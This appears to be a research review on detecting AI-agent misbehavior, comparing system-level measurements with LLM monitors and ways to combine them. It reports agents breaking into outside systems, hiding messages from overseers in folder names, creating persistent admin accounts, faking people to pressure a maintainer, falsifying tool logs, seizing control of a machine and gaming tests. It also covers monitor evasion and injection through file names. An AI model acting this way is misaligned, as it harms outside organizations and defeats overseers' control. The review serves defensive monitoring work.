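|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | The package service had failed under heavy use | Responders found an unauthorized account and added programs. OpenAI made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7 |
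| July 19 | Unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Two alerts came before the break-in, but neither prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had also seen an agent using the message board about a month before the first alert. The instruments detected the activity, but the incident responders didn't recognize how serious it was.

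OpenAI's report also contains evidence that monitors could have caught these agents without measurement. After the incident, OpenAI took a model that reviews tool calls and ran it on some of the runs. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims concern an incident that OpenAI had already studied, and the report gives no false-positive rate for either monitor. Still, they suggest that the transcripts contained plenty of evidence of what the agents were doing.

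Accounts differ on how far a monitor could have trusted those transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified some tool records in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, always in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read.

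Hugging Face, by contrast, had no transcripts and at first didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts through the company's security records. Those records are measurements, but a trained model helped judge them. Anyone outside the company that runs an agent may have only measurements as evidence.

Anthropic, by contrast, found its incidents by reviewing transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models were supposed to be in closed test environments, but a configuration error had left some of them with internet access. In six runs, the models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three in July. The two organizations it managed to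 reach had not noticed the break-ins.

A rule that flagged any outside connection would probably have caught these runs. In one run, the agent scanned about 9,000 outside targets. Anthropic says it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The same rule would have been useless at AISI, where every agent had permission to use the internet.

| Case | What revealed it first | LLM monitoring of the runs at the time |
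|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents | Infrastructure alerts | Focused on internal coding, not research runs like these |
| AISI's test | Tor traffic | No monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran |
| Anthropic's tests | A later review of transcripts | The usual misuse monitoring was off |

None of these cases is known to have included a comparison between measurement and a working LLM monitor. They show that ordinary security instruments can find misbehavior when nobody is reading the transcripts, but not that a reader would have missed it.

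### Loops and drift in programming agents

A programming agent can also waste a run without doing anything dangerous, by repeating a failed command or submitting a repair it never tested. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, a tool that uses fixed rules to detect such problems. It calls a language model only after a rule detects one, and only to suggest what the agent should do next.

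LivePlan checks each step after the agent proposes it and before the harness runs it. Its rules use two summaries of the run. One is a graph in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order of actions. An arrow back to an earlier point means the agent has repeated itself, and several such arrows can indicate a loop. The other is a list of work phases, such as finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code and testing the repair. A missing phase means the agent has skipped part of the job, and seven consecutive steps in one phase count as stagnation.

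The rules cover ten kinds of drift. LivePlan blocks the proposed action for five of them:

- editing before finding the bug
- finishing without a repair
- submitting an untested repair
- going around in circles in the reasoning
- going around in circles in the actions

For the other five (a single repeated action and stagnation in any of four phases), it lets the action run and adds advice. It never blocks more than five times in a row, so a mistaken rule can't stall the agent forever.

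In one run without LivePlan, an agent got stuck writing and running its own test scripts and failed after 55 steps. In a second run on the same task, LivePlan detected the stagnation at step 22. The language model advised the agent to stop testing and inspect the main program, and the agent submitted a correct repair at step 33.

Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with several alternatives on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult repairs to real software projects. In one alternative, a language model reviewed the run every five steps, decided whether anything was wrong and gave advice. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved.

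| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Fixed rules with prewritten advice | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Language model reviews every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan: fixed rules, then advice from a language model | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

LivePlan did best with all three agents and stepped in less often, averaging 1.5 to 3.0 times per run compared with 3.3 to 7.4 for the regular reviews. Its main advantage was doing less damage. Across the three agents, it turned 11 successes into failures, compared with 44 for the regular reviews, and turned nearly as many failures into successes (92 compared with 99). Liu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to misleading advice. In one run, the reviewing model told the agent to keep looking for the bug just after the agent had opened the right part of the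 code.

Some of these changes are due to chance, because an agent working without help can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. When Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks on which two unaided runs had given the same result, LivePlan still came first, but its gains were smaller. With Gemini, its lead over regular reviews shrank to one task out of 213.

The experiment tests when to give advice, not how accurately the rules detect failure. Liu and colleagues report no precision or recall for the rules, but their other figures show that the rules would make a poor alarm. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection, the rules found at least one problem in 78% of unaided runs, averaged over the three agents, and about 50% of the runs succeeded. Even if the rules flagged every failed run, they must also have flagged successful runs amounting to at least 28% of all runs, which is more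 than half of the successes. A false-positive rate above 50% is too high if each alarm goes to a person, though it is tolerable if an alarm only triggers advice.

LivePlan's rules check the agent's steps in the harness and don't measure the machine, so they would miss a loop inside a script, which appears in the log as one command. An LLM monitor can also see the loops that LivePlan detects, and the second model in AgentSight did identify one. Loops in tool calls therefore fail the second condition, although fixed rules find them consistently and with little compute.

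### The behaviors compared

The verdicts in this table show how well the evidence supports the claim that a measurement can catch the behavior reliably and a judge reading the transcript can't. "Shown" means published runs support both parts of the claim. "Plausible" means related evidence supports it without a direct comparison, and "untested" means there isn't even related evidence.

| Behavior | Measurement | Could a judge see it? | Evidence | Verdict |
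|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported connections | Kernel or firewall log | Not if a script opens them silently | The doctored skill's upload was in the system calls but not the transcript | Shown |
| Outbound volume | Bytes sent | Rarely, unless a tool prints the total | The same upload, but no test of a volume limit | Plausible |
| Writes outside the workspace | File log or hashes for the whole disk | Only if the text names the file | Harness checks missed file writes that a kernel control covered | Plausible |
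| Edits to tests | Hashes and a log of edits | Yes, if it reads the tool calls | Judges that read only the finished program couldn't see the edit | Shown for those judges; untested for edits inside scripts |
| Processes that outlive the run | List of processes, accounts and scheduled jobs afterwards | It may see them start, but not that they remain | OpenAI's agents left programs and accounts behind | Plausible |
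| Missing state changes | Query of the database or files | Not unless the agent looked up the right state | State checks separated finished from unfinished file copies much better than a judge did | Shown |
| Loops | Count of repeated actions | Yes, for tool calls | Fixed rules timed advice better than regular LLM reviews | Untested, and tool-call loops fail the second condition |
| Resource use | Processor time and load | It may see the command, but not the load | ROME's mining, which the team found through network traffic | Untested |

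"Shown" doesn't mean the measurement is always right. For example, a single check of a slow storage system accepted many unfinished deletions as complete. The evidence on unreported connections comes mostly from planted attacks, so it establishes that a transcript can omit an upload, but not how often real agents make unreported uploads.

Outbound volume is a plausible but not certain example of a behavior that only measurement catches reliably. An instrument has to supply the number, because a monitor can't count bytes by reading prose, but someone still has to choose a limit. A large upload may be a routine backup, and a private key is small enough to pass under almost any limit. A volume rule would work best for an agent that normally sends very little.

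There is a strong case in principle for measuring writes outside the workspace, but in one example from OpenAI's training runs, the transcript also contained the evidence. The agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, and the interface had no way to set one. The agent overwrote a system settings file to give itself full control of the machine, then changed the time. A fixed rule protecting that file would have caught this, but OpenAI found it by reviewing the agent's reasoning. The final state was what the task required, and the agent received a reward.

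Leftover processes and accounts are easy to miss because a transcript ends when the run does. On July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Leftovers can also affect later runs: agents using a different model had found material from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. A judge reading only the later run might not have been able to tell where that material came from. An inventory after each run could have found at least the accounts and programs, though nobody has compared such an inventory with a judge that reads every run.

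Resource use gets the lowest rating despite the ROME case, because the first alarm in that case came from network traffic. Measuring GPU load might also have revealed the mining, but training keeps GPUs busy too, so high load alone would have been weak evidence. The operator would also have needed to know how much load each task should cause.

### Where only a reader of meaning helps

For some behaviors the problem is reversed. Instruments record all the events, but harmful and harmless versions produce the same record.

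**Deceiving people.** In AISI's most serious case, the agent invented several people and used them to pressure a software project's maintainer into approving its code. When the maintainer questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Apart from the use of Tor, a network log would have contained mostly visits to GitHub, a code-hosting site that many agents use legitimately. Someone had to read the messages to learn that those people were fake.

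OpenAI's agents sent each other messages in folder names. A file record would list thousands of new folders, and a rule could flag that unusual number, but the rule couldn't distinguish a plan to attack another company from a software fault. Only the words in the names show that the agents were asking each other for help with cheating.

A connection log contains no evidence of what an agent believed. Anthropic's three models all attacked real systems after being told in the prompt that they had no internet access. Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that the target wasn't real. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A log could show that the research model stopped, but not why, and it couldn't distinguish a knowing attack from a mistaken one in the other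 two cases. Recorded reasoning provides some evidence of what a model believed, though it is imperfect.

An agent can cheat and still produce a result that looks correct. Ghosh's LLM judge caught every special case that agents had added to satisfy faulty tests, while the fixed rules missed about half.

**False or misleading statements.** An agent can quote the wrong price, misstate a policy or pass on a customer's false claim without changing anything in the database. Code can compare a quoted price with the real one once the number is extracted from the message, but judging whether a summary would mislead a colleague requires reading it.

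## How can measurements and an LLM monitor be combined?

An operator who wants to catch both hidden uploads and misleading summaries needs measurements and a language model that reads text. Four designs combine the two, and they differ in what the language model receives.

| Design | Data flow |
|---|---|
| Measurement as filter | Fixed code checks every run, and the result determines which runs the LLM monitor reads |
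| Measurement as input | Fixed code summarizes what changed, and the monitor reads the summary beside the transcript |
| Judge with access | The monitor queries the files, database or screen itself |
| Claim against record | Fixed code compares what the agent planned or reported with what the instruments recorded |

### Measurement as filter

An operator can combine a cheap check with an LLM monitor in two ways. The check can pass only suspicious runs to the monitor, which saves money but misses every bad run the check doesn't flag. Or the check can block clearly bad runs and pass the rest to the monitor, which catches more bad runs but saves less money.

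*AgentTrust* (2026) tests a tool that compares each action an agent proposes with 170 fixed rules, such as one against deleting everything on the disk, and blocks clear violations. A language model judges the remaining actions. On 630 labeled actions, the rules alone missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions and flagged 2.1% of the harmless ones. Adding the language model cut the misses to 0.3% but raised false alarms to 4.8%. Each model call took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 2 milliseconds for the rules. Calling the model only when the rules gave an uncertain result kept about 80% of the improvement, with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

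The developers had added some rules after these actions revealed gaps in them, so the rules would probably miss more on new actions. A later paper on the tool, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), tested the rules and four LLM judges on actions that are dangerous mainly because of their intent. The rules classified only 48.1% of these correctly, while the LLM judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

These rules check only the text of a request, so they can't detect what a script does once it runs. The checker in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) detects this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and recording its system calls. It also holds back the command's network requests. Fixed rules then decide whether the file changes and requests go through. The rules also follow sensitive data from file to file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report,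 copies a confidential inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the file now contains confidential data.

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's monitor on two collections of coding-agent runs. They tested the monitor with its default rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

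| Runs | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| | LLM, default rules | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| | LLM with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| | LLM, default rules | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| | LLM with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether achieved perfect recall partly because the researchers kept only runs whose actions it could record and model. This excluded background processes, database operations and attacks that break no system-level rule. The researchers had also revised the policy after trying it on benchmark runs. On LinuxArena, the LLM with the policy missed only two attacks and raised fewer false alarms than Tether. But it applied the list of permitted addresses inconsistently and, like the default version, missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

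The results support dividing the work between measurements and an LLM monitor. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other need a language model to inspect their content. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a text search of the whole disk, which opens every secret file even if the agent never uses the contents. An LLM monitor that received the command and its output might recognize when such a search is harmless, but the researchers did not test this pairing.

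### Measurement as input

Measurements can also help an LLM monitor interpret a run that it would have read anyway. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies this to agents that edit infrastructure code, the files that specify a company's servers, networks and access permissions. A dishonest agent could make the requested change and also weaken logging or widen someone's access.

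The paper's information-flow-graph monitor works in three steps:

1. Fixed code works out the infrastructure that the files describe before and after the agent's change.
2. It compares the two versions as graphs of how data and control flow, and lists the differences that affect security.
3. A language model reads this list with the ordinary text diff and scores the change.

| Monitor | Sabotage missed at a 1% false-positive rate | Trained for this task? |
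|---|---|---|
| Plain git diff | 11.6% | No |
| Graph differences and the text diff | 3.5% | No |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 0.0% | Yes |

The graph comparison involves no learning, and the language model that gives the score was not trained on examples of sabotage. A git diff is also a non-learned measurement, so the drop from 11.6% to 3.5% shows the value of preparing a measurement well. This result doesn't compare measurements with an agent's own text.

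The trained random forest missed the least sabotage, with a miss rate below 1% according to a companion abstract, *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety*. But the random forest works only after the fact, while the graph monitor can also check a change before it takes effect. When the graph monitor reversed suspicious changes, the share of runs in which the agent completed both its task and the sabotage fell from 73.1% to 5.0%. The reversals also lowered honest agents' task completion rate by about 8 percentage points.

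The miss rates cover only successful sabotage of the kinds the monitor was built to find. The better summary also improves precision only slightly, because the monitor flags 1% of honest changes with either the graph or the plain diff. If one change in 1,000 were sabotage, about 9% of alarms would be correct with the graph, compared with 8% with the plain diff.

AgentSight uses the same design when it gives its event log to a second language model. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a lighter version, in which fixed rules mark the output of each step as ok, warning or error, and one judge then reads the marked run. The marking is repeatable because the rules are fixed, but a language model writes them in advance from earlier runs, so they can contain that model's mistakes.

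Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, present Agent World Model, which generated 1,000 simulated applications for training agents. After each run, code compares the application's database with its earlier state and extracts the changes relevant to the task. A GPT-5 judge reads the result with the transcript and gives the verdict. Two runs show how each source can correct the other:

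- An agent tried to create a routine in an application with a fault. The database was the same before and after, so a rule that required a change would have failed the run. The judge saw in the transcript that the request had succeeded without needing a change, and it passed the run.
- A tool error led an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. The tool calls succeeded, so a judge with only the transcript could have passed the run. The database comparison showed that the real event had not changed.

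Wang and colleagues also trained agents of three sizes on verdicts from the judge alone, the code alone or both together. Each agent was evaluated on four test scores, and the combination was always best or tied for best. One of the middle-sized agent's scores was 55.5 with the judge alone, 60.0 with the code alone and 65.9 with both. This is only indirect evidence that combining them makes verdicts more accurate, because the scores measure the trained agents' performance. The results also don't settle whether the judge or the code is better alone. Wang and colleagues call the judge alone the weakest method, but with the largest agent it beat the code alone on all four scores.

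The main weakness of this design is that someone has to decide in advance what the summary will contain. The judge may miss a fault that the chosen facts don't reflect, which is also a risk with the ledgers that helped monitors read long transcripts.

### Judge with access

A judge that can query the environment doesn't depend on a summary prepared in advance. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 516 labeled runs of 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office documents. For all but the search tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state and gave the judge tools to inspect it. In the search tasks, the judge could look things up online.

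The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for two judges with and without these tools.

| Tasks | GPT-5 mini, text only | GPT-5 mini, with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, text only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| All tasks | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

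Access helped most with PowerPoint, perhaps because a list of clicks reveals little about how a slide looks. It helped much less with databases, where the transcript may already contain the results of the agent's queries.

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every run would score 67 if half of the runs succeeded. The file and database runs are roughly balanced between successes and failures, so GPT-5 mini with access did hardly better on them than such a judge would. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from text alone, below DeepSeek with access but above GPT-5 mini with access, although Shi and colleagues write that judges with access consistently beat the best text-only judges.

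More queries improved the scores, especially when the limit was low. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. More evidence could also hurt, as in some office tasks where judges did worse with both a screenshot and a text description of the screen than with only one of them.

This design relies on the judge to choose the right query and interpret the answer. A live system may change between the agent's last action and the judge's first query. The judge should have read-only access so that it doesn't damage the evidence or the system. Liu and colleagues, who built LivePlan, also warn that a judge that inspects the environment can be substantially more expensive than one that reads a prompt.

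### Claim against record

Code can also compare what an agent said with what it did. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that logs the tools an agent plans to use and the tools it calls. Fixed code sorts the tools into those the agent planned and used, used without planning, and planned but never used, then gives the session a verdict.

Toruk tested four language models on 2,057 tasks but reports no accuracy for this comparison, and leaves its use on live agents to future work. Both false alarms and missed misbehavior seem likely. Honest agents often change their plans when they learn something new, so an unplanned call is weak evidence of misbehavior. An agent that planned to use the refund tool and then paid the wrong customer would still match its plan. The log also comes from code attached to the agent's own program, so it is easier to tamper with than a record kept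 elsewhere.

Reports of finished work are easier to check than plans. In tests, for example, Orzechowski and colleagues' file-copying system accepted an agent's report only when a separate program found the expected file.

The same approach would work for the coding agent that claimed to have fixed a billing program. A language model would split the agent's closing message into separate claims. Deterministic code would then compare each claim with the record and list any important change that the message omitted.

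| In the closing message | In the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrected invoice.py | The file did not change | Contradicted |
| All 48 tests now pass | The last test run had 48 passes | Confirmed |
| Nothing about the test file | One line replaced | Unreported |
| Nothing about an upload | 18,432 bytes sent to one outside address | Unreported |

The contradicted claim is reason enough to flag the run, whatever the agent intended. The other two problems need more evidence. An LLM monitor could read the developer's request, the edited line and the company's billing rules to judge whether the old test was wrong. For the upload, checking the destination against a fixed list of approved crash-report addresses would be more reliable than relying on the monitor.

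Someone still has to define which changes are important, because no developer wants a report on all 31 processes. The model can also make mistakes when it extracts claims. If it took "corrected it" to mean the test file, the comparison would miss the contradiction. If the agent had written only "The tests pass now", the comparison would find omissions but no false claim.

### Flag if either, or flag if both

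An operator with two detectors can flag a run when either detector flags it or only when both do. Flagging when either does misses a bad run only if both detectors miss it, but it includes every false alarm from each detector. Requiring both produces fewer false alarms but misses every bad run that either detector misses.

Suppose that each detector misses 10% of bad runs and flags 2% of good ones. If their errors are independent, they will both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of bad runs and both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of good ones. The two rules then give:

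- **Flag if either:** misses 1% of bad runs and flags 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.0004 = 3.96% of good ones.
- **Flag if both:** misses 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 19% of bad runs and flags 0.04% of good ones.

Now suppose that the detectors often make the same mistakes. Each has the same error rates as before, but 5% of bad runs are missed by both detectors and 1% of good runs are flagged by both. The table shows both cases for 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad.

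| Rule | Errors | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Flag if either | Independent | 99 | 392 | 20% |
| Flag if either | Shared | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| Flag if both | Independent | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Flag if both | Shared | 85 | 99 | 46% |

Under "flag if either", the second detector catches only five extra bad runs instead of nine, because the two detectors tend to miss the same runs. Under "flag if both", the biggest problem is that they tend to flag the same good runs, which raises the number of false alarms from 4 to 99.

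*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often detectors miss the same cases, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. AgentTrust's rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and one LLM judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3% (7 actions), close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% would share about 1.1% if independent, but they missed the same 5.2% (29 actions), which is about half of each judge's misses.

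The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link between the mistakes of rules and judges, so Yang does not conclude that the two are independent. Independence alone also doesn't make a detector useful, since the rules missed 46 of 87 cloud and infrastructure actions in a set they were not written for. The test had no attacker trying to defeat both detectors. These rules read only the text of an action, and a detector that records the action's effects might share even fewer mistakes with a judge.

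A detector's accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much it will add to an existing monitor. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the number of cases the rules missed by about a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that three judges together had missed. An operator choosing a new check should therefore test it on cases that the existing monitor got wrong.

### What a filter saves

A filter that sends only suspicious runs to an LLM is a "flag if both" system in which the second detector runs only when the first one raises an alarm. The following example shows what that could save. All the figures are invented:

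- The company has 10,000 runs a day, of which 100 are bad.
- The filter flags 90% of bad runs and 10% of good ones, at negligible cost.
- The LLM monitor reads 50,000 tokens per run at $4 per million tokens, or $0.20 per run.
- The monitor flags 90% of the bad runs it reads and 2% of the good ones.
- The errors of the filter and the monitor are independent.

| | Monitor reads every run | Filter first |
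|---|---|---|
| Runs read | 10,000 | 1,080 |
| Daily cost | $2,000 | $216 |
| Bad runs caught | 90 | 81 |
| Good runs flagged | 198 | 20 |

The filter saves $1,784 a day but misses nine bad runs, which is about $198 saved per missed run. It also spares reviewers 178 false alarms. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed run can do, so it would be reasonable when the monitor is looking for untidy code but reckless when it is looking for stolen keys.

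The price of reading runs matters just as much. Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 to judge up to 1,024 runs. At that rate, reading all 10,000 runs would cost about $18, and the filter would save less than $2 for each bad run it missed. A filter also saves less when it has more false positives. Falco's default rules flagged every agent session in one test, so using them as a filter would save nothing.

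The operator also needs to know what the filter misses. Reading a random 5% of the 8,920 runs that the filter cleared would cost another $89 a day. The sample would include only about one bad run every two days, so estimating the filter's miss rate well would take months.

### What grounding does not fix

An LLM monitor can receive the right measurement and still reach the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues had three language models each judge the same 100 runs five times, with the database comparison available every time. On 9% to 24% of the runs, depending on the model, the five verdicts were not unanimous. Liu and colleagues similarly object that scoring guides still depend on the model applying them correctly and consistently.

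Wang and colleagues tell their judge that the database check may be wrong and not to rely on it fully. This lets the judge accept a valid run that a faulty rule rejected, but it also lets the judge dismiss a correct measurement. An operator can reduce this risk by not letting the judge overrule checks that settle a question on their own, such as whether a refund exists. Where the check itself may be faulty, a disagreement between it and the judge is a good reason to ask a person.

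A more serious problem is that an accurate record can contain text that the agent wrote. File names, code comments and command arguments reach the monitor through diffs and event logs. If an agent creates a file called "security_team_approved_ignore_this_change.txt", the file log will record the name correctly, and a language model may treat it as information about the change or even as an instruction. The information-flow-graph monitor is exposed to this too, because its language model reads the raw code diff.

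*ScopeJudge* (2026) studies this problem in judges that approve or reject the tool calls of security-testing agents, comparing five choices of what to show the judge. The smallest input is the fixed policy and the proposed call, and the largest is the full transcript so far. Adding tool outputs or the agent's reasoning gives the judge more context, but also makes it more likely that hostile text will influence the judge. In one option, a language model summarizes each tool output first, but that model also has to read the hostile text.

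Code can remove some of this text before the monitor reads the record. It could replace a file's name with "new file 3, in the tests folder" and report only its size and whether its contents changed. This would block the message in the name but also hide useful information, such as the name of a private key. A hard-coded check that runs separately from the monitor avoids this tradeoff, because comparing two hashes doesn't involve interpreting the file's text.

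The measurements may also be false. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker sends false reports that a safe library keeps failing and a malicious one works, so the agent begins recommending the malicious one. A monitor that used the same records would find no evidence against that recommendation. The paper suggests comparing the events each program sent with those the central log received, and checking whether a single source supplied most of the failures.
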